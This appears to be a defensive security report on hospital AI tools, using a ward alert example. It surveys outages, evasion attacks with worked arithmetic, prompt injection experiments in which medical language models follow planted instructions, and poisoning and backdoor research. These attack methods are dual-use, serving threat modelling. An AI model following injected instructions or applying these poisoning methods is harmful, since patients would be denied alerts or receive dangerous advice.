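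The attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points, or 34% relative to the average of 3.74%. Using hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group gave an increase of 1.40 points, or 38% relative to an average of 3.64%. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points and 0.5 to 2.3 points, so it is much more certain that the death rate rose than by how much. Without the two largest attacks, the main estimate fell to 1.15 points and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, but the alternative estimate remained significant.

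In the earlier manuscript of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the effect could therefore be a change in where patients died, for instance if an attack delayed the transfer of dying patients to other care. They did not establish whether this happened. They also note that many attacks caused little or no disruption, so the average probably understates the effect of a severe attack.

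The evidence on neighbouring hospitals is mixed. The published study found no significant increase in deaths among patients already admitted there. But Straw and colleagues cite research on cardiac arrests outside hospital, which found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked hospital. Both results can be right, because a few minutes' delay matters far more to someone arriving in cardiac arrest than to most inpatients. However, the second result comes from a single attack and probably few patients.

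Another study in the review compared a hospital's yearly mortality figures and found no difference between years with and without an attack. But a short rise in deaths is hard to detect in yearly figures. A 34% rise lasting three weeks would raise the yearly figure by only about 2%.

Straw and colleagues collected 316 reports of harm, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from posts on Reddit. They say these reports cannot show how often each type of harm occurs. The posts are hard to verify, but the official record is also incomplete, because staff often have to report incidents through the computer system that the attack has disabled.

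### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Tully and colleagues were already scanning the internet-facing services of US hospitals to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the two weeks before the failure with the two weeks after it. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%).

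The researchers identified 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including access to scans, health records and fetal monitoring. More than half of the services were irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify. About 58% of the disrupted hospital services recovered within six hours, and 8% took more than 48 hours.

These scans ran only every few hours and could not probe inside a hospital's network. A failed connection strongly suggests that a service was down, but staff may have had another way to reach it. The study also did not measure what happened to patients.

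Malicious outages seem to last longer than accidental ones. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that have to work without their normal systems after an attack. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for the CrowdStrike failure, which describes the recovery of individual services rather than the disruption of whole hospitals. But there is good reason to expect recovery from an attack to take longer. Technicians knew what had caused the CrowdStrike failure and how to repair it, even though they had to visit each computer. After an attack, they also have to find out whether the intruder is still there and which data they can trust.

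The ward team's threat model should also include this failure. Security software can run on the model server with enough control to crash the server, so the threat model should treat the company that updates the software like any other supplier.

### Losing the tool or losing everything

Most of this evidence concerns hospitals that lost record systems, laboratory services, imaging or several of these at once. None of it isolates the effect of losing an AI decision-support tool, so a hospital cannot use the 34–38% increase in deaths to estimate what would happen if its alert tool stopped.

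In the ward illustration, losing the tool cuts the share of deteriorating patients recognised in time from 80% to 65%. A six-hour outage would therefore mean about 0.1 fewer patients recognised in time, and a 24-day outage about 11 fewer. Only some of these late recognitions would lead to a death.

The 65% estimate depends on nurses still being able to read the records, get blood results and call a doctor. A ransomware attack on the whole hospital could prevent all of this and disable the tool. Straw and colleagues describe nurses who gave patients bells and whistles because the call alarms had failed. The share that staff recognise in time could then fall well below 65%, so the threat model needs a separate row for that outage, with its own estimate and fallback procedure.

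A hospital could measure the effect of losing only the tool by recording how quickly staff recognise deterioration during planned maintenance, when the tool is off but everything else works. With three deteriorating patients a day, it would need 60 to 80 patients, or three to four weeks of accumulated downtime, to reliably distinguish a timely recognition rate of 65% from one of 80%.

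## Manipulating predictions through the input data

An attacker who wants the ward to overlook a sick patient may need to change only one number that the model receives. In this kind of attack, called evasion, the attacker does not alter the trained model but looks for the smallest permitted change to its input that moves the score across the threshold. The permitted changes depend on which inputs the attacker can reach and which false values would pass as genuine.

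### The smallest change that removes an alert

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a toy version of the illustrative ward alert tool with only two inputs: heart rate, in beats per minute, and lactate, in millimoles per litre. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

log-odds = −6 + (0.04 × heart rate) + (0.8 × lactate)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient will deteriorate. A value of 0 means a probability of 50%, and the toy tool sends an alert at 0 or above. A patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 3.0 has log-odds of −6 + 4.4 + 2.4 = 0.8, a probability of 69%, so the tool alerts the nurse.

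The score is 0.8 above the threshold, and this distance is the margin. Changing an input by some amount changes the log-odds by that amount times the input's weight. To use up the margin with a single input, the attacker therefore needs:

change needed = margin / weight

For lactate this is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0, and for heart rate it is 0.8 / 0.04 = 20. A slightly larger change in either removes the alert, such as a recorded lactate of 1.9 or a recorded heart rate of 89. The probability falls only to 48% or 49%, but the nurse sees no alert.

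An attacker who can change both inputs can split the margin between them, lowering lactate by just over 0.5 and heart rate by just over 10. The more inputs there are, the smaller each change can be. If a model had 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.8, lowering each one by just over 0.0001 would cancel the same margin. This is the main reason images are so easy to manipulate invisibly, since a medical scan can have hundreds of thousands of pixels.

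Patients far above the threshold are harder to hide. With a heart rate of 150 and a lactate of 6.0, the log-odds are 4.8. To cancel that by changing only one value, an attacker would have to record a lactate below zero or a heart rate below 30. The attacker could instead change both, to a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 2.0, but a nurse beside a monitor that reads 150 would have a good chance of noticing. Borderline patients are the easiest to hide, and they are also the ones for whom a warning adds most to what staff can see for themselves.

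In a neural network, each input's effect on the score depends on the other inputs, so no single weight describes it. An attacker who has the model can calculate how steeply the score changes with each input at the current values, change the inputs slightly in the direction that best moves the score toward the desired result, and repeat. Vassilev and colleagues note that this works directly on images because pixel values vary continuously. An attacker without the model has to estimate the slopes from queries or calculate them on a copy of the model.

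### Who can make each change

The same wrong score can come from very different actions, and different people are able to carry them out.

| Change | Example | Who can make it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible change to an image | Slightly altered pixels in a retinal scan | Anyone who can write to the file between scanner and model, such as an outside clinic or an intruder | Comparison with the scanner's original |
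| Plausible false value in a record | Lactate entered as 1.9 instead of 3.0 | A nurse, a laboratory employee, or an intruder with write access | The laboratory's own copy |
| Tampered sensor | A healthy visitor wears the patient's sensor, or a device alters its signal | The patient, a visitor, or someone who controls the wireless link | A second measurement at the bedside |
| Truthful but strategic behaviour | A patient walks quickly up and down before a pulse check | The person being scored | A repeat measurement after rest |
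| Instructions hidden in text or an image | A sentence in a referral letter tells a language model what to conclude | Anyone whose documents the model reads | Someone reading the original document |

An invisible change to a scan exploits a weakness in the model, but a doctor looking at the scan still sees what was there before. A false lactate result would mislead the doctor too, and a better model would not help much, because 1.9 could be another patient's true result.

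*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, explains that the usual measures of small changes come from images and work less well for tables of data, where some fields cannot change and others depend on one another. For example, switching a patient's recorded sex changes one digit but might contradict a pregnancy test in the same record, while lowering lactate from 3.0 to 1.9 cuts the value by more than a third without contradicting anything. *SurvAttack* (2024), a black-box attack on models that estimate survival from health records, uses a structured vocabulary of medical terms to choose its changes.

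Strategic behaviour is the hardest case to classify because every value in the record can be true. Suppose a patient in the ward illustration has a heart rate of 95 and a lactate of 2.0, which gives log-odds of −0.6. A brisk walk could raise the heart rate by 15 beats a minute, enough to trigger an alert. The reading would be accurate, but the model was trained on patients who were mostly resting. In hiring, an applicant might raise their score by rewriting an honest résumé in the words of the job advertisement. If the applicant instead takes a course and becomes better at the job, the higher score is deserved. The team has to ask whether the behaviour changes the outcome that the tool predicts or only the indicator it uses.

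Institutions can behave strategically too. A hospital paid according to the severity of its cases has a reason to choose the most serious diagnosis code the rules allow. *The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that for administrative tools, these gaps between coded data and patients' real condition are a more practical target than finely calculated perturbations. An attacker would only have to widen an existing gap.

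### Early experiments on medical images

Concern about evasion in medicine grew after Finlayson and colleagues published *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* in 2019. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks in ophthalmology, recounts their argument that the US healthcare system gives people both a reason and an opportunity to manipulate medical models. For example, an insurer may have to cover a procedure if a patient meets set criteria.

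They also gave technical reasons. Experts often disagree about borderline images, so it is hard to prove that an output is wrong. Because medical images are highly standardised, an altered image does not have to work under different lighting or from different angles. Many medical models share the same basic design, so an attack that works on one may work on others.

In the same year, Mirsky and colleagues used a generative model to add lung cancers to CT scans and remove real ones. Radiologists misread most of the altered scans, even when they knew that some tampering had taken place, and the changes also fooled screening software. Asking a radiologist to check the software's answer is a reasonable precaution against invisible perturbations, which affect only the model, but it offers little protection against this attack, which also changes what the radiologist sees.

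Evidence on human readers is limited. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested only one diagnostic model, and its authors call for further work on how altered images affect radiologists' own diagnoses.

### False readings in patient data

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that use patients' measurements. One predicts blood glucose, and they tested it on data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. The other two predict death and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from much larger sets of hospital records. The attacker can change readings on the way from the sensor to a phone app and can read the patient's other data, which helps keep the false values consistent. In some tests, the attacker also has complete knowledge of the model.

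In the glucose tests, the attacker raised current readings so that the model would forecast high blood sugar. A patient who followed the model's advice might take insulin unnecessarily and end up with dangerously low blood sugar. The attack almost always turned normal readings into apparent high blood sugar for two of the twelve patients, but it was much less effective on others.

False values were also harder to detect in patients with unstable readings. Software trained to spot unusual data missed many of the false values for a patient whose glucose was naturally high, because they resembled that patient's genuine readings. The researchers tested only whether software could detect the false values, so the experiment does not establish whether a doctor or patient would have noticed them.

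The false values may also be less physiologically plausible than claimed. The glucose attacks could use any value up to 499 mg/dL, the highest in the dataset. A reading of 499 is possible, but it would look absurd five minutes after a reading of 100. Two of the white-box methods limited the change to 20 mg/dL, which would be easier to miss. For the model that predicts death, the attacker used pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats a minute, although the highest rate in the data was 130.

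*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) puts all the answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and describes changes of 1.5 to 2.0 as still medically plausible, even though a change of 2.0 covers the entire scale. The paper acknowledges that staff could easily spot some of these changes, such as a 20-year-old's recorded age becoming 60. It includes them partly to represent online diagnosis, where a clinician might not be able to check the data.

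Some products do expose the access that these attacks require. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), researchers fed false readings to a glucose-monitoring app through a known weakness in its Bluetooth connection to the meter, without having to break into the model or the app. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), researchers examined 15 devices by hand and judged 11 to be susceptible to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They based this judgement on known weaknesses and possible attack routes, not on successful attacks against the 11 devices.

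These routes are hard for a hospital to find. *SAMD* (2026), which presents a tool for finding them, points out that the weakness may be in a sensor, a phone's operating system or a communication protocol, and that judging its effect on a patient takes knowledge of machine learning, security and medicine. In the ward illustration, even a flawless model could depend on a bedside monitor made by a company the vendor has never dealt with.

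### Weather forecasts

The rule about splitting the margin applies especially strongly to AI weather models because they have millions of inputs. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, Google's AI weather model. GenCast starts from a description of the current weather at 65,160 points around the globe, with more than five million values in total. The attacker knows the model completely and can add slight noise to those values.

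Researchers chose 100 cities at random from the 1,000 most populous and tried to create false forecasts of extreme wind, heat or rain two days ahead. Adding noise equal to about 0.08% of the normal uncertainty in the weather data was enough, on average, to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. At the largest amount they allowed, 0.25%, the forecast wind speed rose by an average of 30.7 metres a second, enough to change a forecast of a calm day into one of a hurricane.

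In the experiments, the attacker spreads noise over the whole grid, and a percentage limits how strong it can be. The paper's summary describes this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which wrongly suggests that access to one measurement in a thousand would be enough. The researchers argue that a single polar-orbiting satellite could provide the necessary influence, because it passes over nearly every point twice a day.

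Altering the input data also hid real events. GenCast no longer predicted the rain from Cyclone Amphan in 2020 or the European heat wave of 2006, and it moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans. These three cases were selected, so they show that hiding an event is possible but not how often it would succeed.

A statistical test that looked for excess noise would have detected about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain, even with perfect knowledge of the normal noise level. No human forecasters took part, but an experienced one would probably have questioned the altered forecast in the heat-wave example, which gave summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea. The researchers suggest that an attacker could avoid suspicion by aiming for a specific, believable temperature.

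In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the initial conditions that steered forecasts towards targets chosen in advance. *FABLE* (2025) attempts to change the forecast in one area without leaving traces elsewhere. It cites an earlier attack that changed a rainfall forecast for Iowa but left visible disturbances in other regions, where somebody checking the input might have found them.

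### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model may follow instructions in text it was only meant to process. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the harmful instruction, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. In an indirect one, the instruction is in something else the model reads, such as a document, a web page or an image. The attacker needs suitable wording and a way to get it into the model's input, but doesn't need to access the model's internals or calculate margins.

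Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They ran 12 medical situations three times on each model. The models gave unsafe or unsuitable advice in 102 of 108 conversations with an injected instruction (94%), compared with 4 of 108 without one. Some of the injections included invented research or treatment guidelines. The bad advice persisted two turns later in 69% of the conversations.

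They then tested three flagship models of the time on the most dangerous scenario, in which the model recommends thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. With so few attempts, even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of only about 50%. The companies have also released newer models since. No clinician reviewed the advice in these simulations, and an ordinary patient would be less likely than a doctor to recognise the danger.

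The access this experiment assumes the attacker has is a bigger weakness than the number of attempts. In the flagship test, malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message before it reached the model. Code with that much control could often also alter the model's answer on the screen, so the attacker might not need prompt injection.

An attacker needs less access to put an instruction inside an image, because the image may come from outside the hospital. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer and added instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instructions in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in an earlier image, and carried out 594 attacks on four models.

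| Model | Cancers missed without the injection | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that these general-purpose models also missed many cancers without any attack. The researchers chose lesions that looked highly suspicious, so a doctor who examined the image would probably have found most of them. The danger is greatest if the model's answer determines whether a doctor examines the image.

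Some of the instructions were in faint or tiny lettering. Clusmann and colleagues describe this lettering as not obvious to human observers, but they report no test with human readers. Faint lettering was much less effective than large, clear text against the two Claude models, but about as effective against the other two. An attacker may therefore have to choose between hiding the text from people and making sure the model reads it.

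*AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports an even larger effect in skin cancer, where a single inserted word reduced the accuracy of three leading models from about 60% to almost zero. The researchers chose the word because it contradicted the correct diagnosis, which a real attacker might not know, and they describe the result as an upper limit on the vulnerability. An old or mistaken label on a photograph could have a similar effect by accident.

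In the ward illustration, if a language model summarised patients' documents, anyone who could send the hospital a referral letter could influence what the nurse reads.

### Are the laboratory attacks realistic?

A common objection is that an attacker with the access assumed in these experiments would have easier options. An insider who can edit a patient's record can type in a lactate of 1.9 without calculating any slopes, or delete the result. The more precise attacks also assume that the attacker can change the numbers that reach the model, but in practice people control only the things that produce those numbers.

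*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) supports this objection. The researchers attacked models that classify network traffic and allowed every input to change. They state that a successful change to these numbers does not prove that anyone could produce matching traffic. They also compared each attack with random noise of the same size, which few of the experiments described here do. In one test, the attack fooled a conventional model 65% of the time, compared with 26% for random noise. For another model, random noise did almost as well as the attack at the larger sizes. A high success rate can therefore mean that a model is fragile in general, and ordinary measurement errors may then also be a problem.

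The weather attack depends on even more conditions. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an attacker without access to the model would need about 500 days to make 1,000 queries, because the system produces a forecast only every 12 hours. Forecasts are also updated continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues altered the combined weather grid itself, while a real attacker could alter only the observations that go into it.

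They reply that the leading weather models are public, so it is fair to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the model. They also limited the noise to less than they believe one satellite could contribute, and they expect future models to work directly from observations, which would remove the intermediate grid. Some of the best-known evasion attacks required no access to a computer. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that a model misclassified as speed limit signs, and people whose glasses caused a recognition system to misidentify them.

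The objection is persuasive for finely calculated attacks on a closed system such as the ward tool, where almost anyone able to carry them out could do something simpler. It is much weaker for false readings, strategic behaviour and hidden instructions, because patients, staff and outside clinics supply the data as part of their normal role. For these routes, a list of who can change each input, and by how much, is more useful than an attack's success rate in experiments. In the ward example, the team could take last month's alerts, calculate the margin for each, and count how many would have disappeared if lactate had been 1.1 lower. It could then ask whether anyone would have compared the record with the laboratory's copy before the next blood test.

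## Manipulating predictions through the training data or the model

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the model itself so that the tool behaves wrongly. In the ward illustration, a false lactate result changes one patient's score, but if the vendor later trains a new model on that record, the false value can also affect future patients. An attacker with enough access can also change the model file, the alert threshold or another setting directly.

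### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. The filters learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more genuine mail. Label flipping, which gives training examples the wrong labels, is simpler, but an attacker may have to corrupt a large percentage of the data to ruin a model this way. The damage is usually easy to notice because standard performance measures drop sharply.

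Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen cases or for one group. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by adding wrongly labelled examples of the chosen kind. To affect a whole group, the attacker must add false examples in proportion to the group's size. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor has no visible effect until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In the first backdoor poisoning attack, published in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model then put any image with the patch into the category the researchers had chosen. Other researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. In the ward illustration, the trigger could be an unusual but harmless combination of typed values. The tool would score all other patients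 normally, so a test on ordinary records would not reveal the backdoor.

The access an attacker needs, and how long the damage lasts, differ between these attacks and direct changes to the tool.

| Attack | Access needed | Who gets wrong scores or alerts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Many training records or labels | Everyone | Until the vendor retrains without the false records |
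| Targeted poisoning | Records or labels for one group | That group | The same, or longer if the errors affect new labels |
| Backdoor | Training data or code, and later the input | Patients whose data contain the trigger | Possibly through later training on clean data |
| Altered model file | Write access to the server or update channel | Whomever the attacker chooses | Until someone installs a clean version |
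| Changed threshold or setting | Administrator login or support account | Everyone, or patients near the threshold | Until someone corrects it, possibly through several model updates |

### How 200 false records can hide a group of patients

Suppose the vendor in the ward illustration has 100,000 training records, one per patient per day. 200 of them share a rare combination of values, and the patient deteriorated in half of those. An insider adds 200 false records with the same combination, all labelled "did not deteriorate".

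learned risk before = 100 / 200 = 50%

learned risk after = 100 / 400 = 25%

The dataset has grown by only 0.2%, but half of the records with the rare combination are now false. If the tool sends an alert at a risk of 40% or more, patients with that combination no longer trigger one.

The attack does not change the tool's overall accuracy, the share of records it classifies correctly, on the genuine records. Before the attack, the tool sent alerts for all 200 patients and was correct for the 100 who deteriorated. Now it sends none and is correct for the 100 who did not. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. With the illustration's fixed figures, the tool classifies 94.7% of records correctly, while a tool that never sent an alert would classify 99.25% correctly.

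Testing on contaminated data can make the attack look like an improvement. If the test includes the 200 false records, the old model gets 300 of the 400 records with the rare combination wrong, while the poisoned model gets only 100 wrong. Measured overall accuracy rises by about 0.2 percentage points.

A more useful check is the share of deteriorating patients that the tool flags, measured on records the attacker could not change. At the ward's usual rate, 750 of the 100,000 genuine records would involve deterioration, and the tool would flag 450. If the attack made it miss 100 of those, the share would fall from 60% to 47%. The total number of alerts would fall by only about 4%, less than one a day, so nurses would probably not notice. But this check could also miss an attack on a rarer combination. If only 20 patients had the combination, 20 false records would halve the learned risk,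 and the share flagged would fall by little more than one percentage point.

### The retraining loop

The effect of poisoning can fade if the vendor keeps adding correct records. Suppose the vendor adds records for another 200 patients with the rare combination each year, of whom 100 deteriorate, and retrains the model on everything it has collected. The learned risk rises from 25% to 33% after one year, 37.5% after two, and 40% after three, when the alerts return.

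This recovery depends on the hospital recording every deterioration. In the illustration, staff without the tool recognise only 65% of deteriorating patients in time. If the ward notes recorded only those 65 of every 100, the vendor would receive the other 35 labelled as not having deteriorated. The learned risk would then stay below 32.5%, however many years of records the vendor added, and the alerts would never return.

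Discarding old records would not correct the error either. A model trained only on the latest year would still learn a risk of 65 in 200, or 32.5%, even though its training data would contain none of the insider's false records. The assumption is pessimistic, because hospitals normally record deaths and transfers to intensive care. A team can find out how pessimistic it is by checking whether its outcome labels depend on someone responding to an alert.

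False inputs can also cause lasting errors, even if every label is correct. Suppose someone enters low lactate values to hide sick patients from the tool. When the patients deteriorate, nurses record this truthfully, so the vendor receives records of people who deteriorated with apparently normal lactate. A model retrained on enough of these records will give lactate less weight. Later patients with high lactate will then get lower scores, although nobody has altered their data.

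Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on software that detects intrusions into industrial plants. Owners often retrain this software on live data because a plant's normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during this training, so the software learns to accept them and later misses the real attack.

### The January 2026 review of healthcare AI

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025. It concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. It also claims that success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the dataset, which would mean that a larger dataset gives no protection.

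The review then describes eight hypothetical attack scenarios. In one, an insider adds about 250 images to a training set of a million so that the model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI scribes write the visits into the patient records, and the health system later trains its models on them. The attacker would not need to break into any system, and Abtahi and colleagues put the cost of recruitment at $20,000 to $200,000.

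The review gives five of its eight scenarios a confidence rating of "medium" and the other three, including the scripted visits, a rating of "low". None receives "high", the rating for scenarios that healthcare-relevant experiments directly support. The detection delays of 6 to 12 months are estimates based on expert judgement, not measurements of real incidents, and elsewhere the review gives a range of 6 to 24 months.

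The sample counts have a firmer basis, but they come from laboratory experiments, many of them on general benchmarks. The review's explanation for why the share of poisoned samples does not matter is also weak. According to the review, a model is trained on its data three to five times, so it encounters 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times. But it also encounters every clean sample three to five times, so the repetition does not change the ratio of poisoned to clean samples.

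### Does the number of samples matter, or their share?

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish.

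With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

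In a separate test, the researchers found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Gibberish is also much easier to notice than a plausible but wrong medical score.

Alber and colleagues at New York University planted medical misinformation instead of a trigger. NYU Langone, their own institution, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and that common benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. According to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which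 cost $5 to generate. This increased harmful content by 4.8%.

TechSpot quotes Alber and colleagues as saying that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times the original 2,000 articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, not a fixed number of articles. The estimate is an extrapolation, so the two sets of experiments do not directly contradict each other.

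Competition from clean data probably explains the difference. An artificial trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text gives the model almost no examples that contradict the backdoor. In the fine-tuning tests, the data that grew a hundredfold was harmless requests, while the number of harmful requests with a correct refusal always equalled the number of poisoned ones. False articles about vaccines, however, compete with accurate ones, and a larger dataset will usually contain more accurate articles.

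In the ward example, too, if the vendor collected ten times as many records with the same mix of patients, 2,000 would have the rare combination, and 200 false records would lower the learned risk only from 50% to 45%. The insider would need 2,000 false records to halve it. But if none of the additional patients had the combination, 200 would still be enough. The team should therefore compare the number of false records an attacker could add with the number of genuine records that share the pattern.

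### Small predictive models

The range of 100 to 500 samples does not reliably apply to a small model such as the one in the ward tool, where the number could be much lower. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single false record can plant a backdoor in a linear model or a common type of neural network. The attacker needs to know general facts about the training, such as the number of records and the largest possible input, but does not need to see any of the records.

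However, the false record may need extreme values to outweigh all the clean records in the direction the attacker chooses. For a linear classifier with 20 inputs and 100,000 training records, the general formula gives a record tens of thousands of times larger than the largest genuine one. Much smaller records worked in the experiments, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a check for unusual data would catch them. In the ward example, a simple range check would reject a heart rate of 5,000.

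The proof includes a special case that resembles the trigger phrase in the language-model experiments. If an input is always zero in the clean data, the size of the false record no longer has to grow with the number of clean records. In the ward tool, such an input might be the field for a blood test the hospital no longer uses. An insider could fill in that field in one training record, then use it later as a trigger. The vendor could prevent this by removing unused inputs from the model.

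A simple model can also be harder to poison. The calculation for the rare combination assumes that the model can learn a separate risk for it, as a decision tree can. A logistic regression without a separate input for the combination can only adjust weights that affect all its predictions. Those weights must also fit all 100,000 genuine records, so the 200 false ones might have little effect.

Experiments on health records confirm that ordinary predictive models can learn backdoors. *SoK* (2024) used intensive-care data to train a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict death from 17 measurements. The trigger was a small random change to some of the numerical values. The backdoor worked more often as the share of poisoned records rose. But in a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned records rises with their share, so the effects of the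 two cannot be separated from this result.

An attacker can also make the trigger look more natural. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) describes a trigger that imitates the properties of medical variables and is hard to detect in training or in use. *BadCLM* (2024) extends backdoor attacks to four clinical language models that predict deaths in hospital.

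### Supplied models

A hospital that buys a model usually cannot inspect the data behind it. Retraining the model on clean local records might not remove a backdoor, because attackers can design one to survive when the buyer retrains only the last few layers of a neural network. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks that need no false data. Someone with access to the training environment can build a backdoor into the model's structure, or make the model perform worse on chosen categories by manipulating the randomness used in training.

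One poisoned model can affect many customers. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical supplier whose model reaches 50 to 200 institutions, none of which sees enough cases to recognise the pattern. Real institutions would have the same difficulty with rare triggers. If a trigger appeared in 100 patients a year across 100 hospitals, each hospital would see an average of one case a year.

Models developed in-house are also vulnerable. Abtahi and colleagues point out that insiders can poison a hospital's own training data just as effectively, and that in-house developers often start from someone else's pretrained model. These developers may also have less security expertise than a large vendor.

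### Training shared across hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server combines the changes, often by averaging them, and sends the updated model back to the hospitals.

With 50 equally weighted hospitals, a plain average gives each one 2% of the influence. An attacker who controlled one hospital could multiply its change by 50 to cancel out the averaging. The server can discard unusually large or odd changes, but Vassilev and colleagues report that determined attackers can design changes that get past this filter.

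An attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the participants to ruin the shared model for everyone, but one compromised participant may be enough to plant a backdoor. Most of these backdoors disappear if the attacker stops taking part regularly. They last longer if the attacker puts them in parameters that the model seldom uses, because later training changes those parameters less.

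Tracing the source is difficult because the server never sees the patient records. A hospital may also send unusual changes because its patients are unusual, so a strict filter could exclude data that the shared model lacks.

### Altered models, thresholds and settings

An attacker who can write to the model server can change the model's weights directly, without waiting for retraining. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's weights was enough to insert false medical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts.

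An intruder can alter a small model by hand. In the toy version of the ward tool, a patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 3.0 has log-odds of 0.8, which triggers an alert. Halving the lactate weight from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the log-odds to −0.4, and the alert disappears. Comparing the patient's record with the laboratory's copy would not reveal the change, because the two would still match.

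An attacker needs even less knowledge to raise the threshold. If the toy tool sent alerts at log-odds of 1 (a probability of 73%) instead of 0 (50%), every patient with a margin below 1 would lose their alert. To hide the same patients by changing only their lactate results, an attacker would have to lower each result by up to 1.25. A changed threshold affects every patient at the next round of scoring, within 15 minutes.

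The vendor's next update would replace an altered model file, but it might not reset an altered threshold. Other altered settings can also survive an update, including the rule for filling gaps in the data. If someone changed that rule from "use the last known value" to "use a normal value", a sick patient whose oxygen sensor fell off would start to look healthy.

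## How corrupting predictions differs from taking the tool offline

Suppose, in the ward illustration, someone steals the vendor's support account. They could encrypt the model server, which would stop the scores, or tamper with the model so that sick patients get low scores. Either way, a deteriorating patient gets no alert. In an outage, nurses would know they had no warnings and could check patients more often, but the altered model would appear to work, so they might take the lack of an alert to mean that the patient is well.

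### The two attacks compared

| | Outage | Corrupted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Ransom, disruption or revenge | Changing particular decisions, causing hidden harm or discrediting the tool |
| Access needed | Sometimes only a network connection | A way to change an input, a label, the model or a setting |
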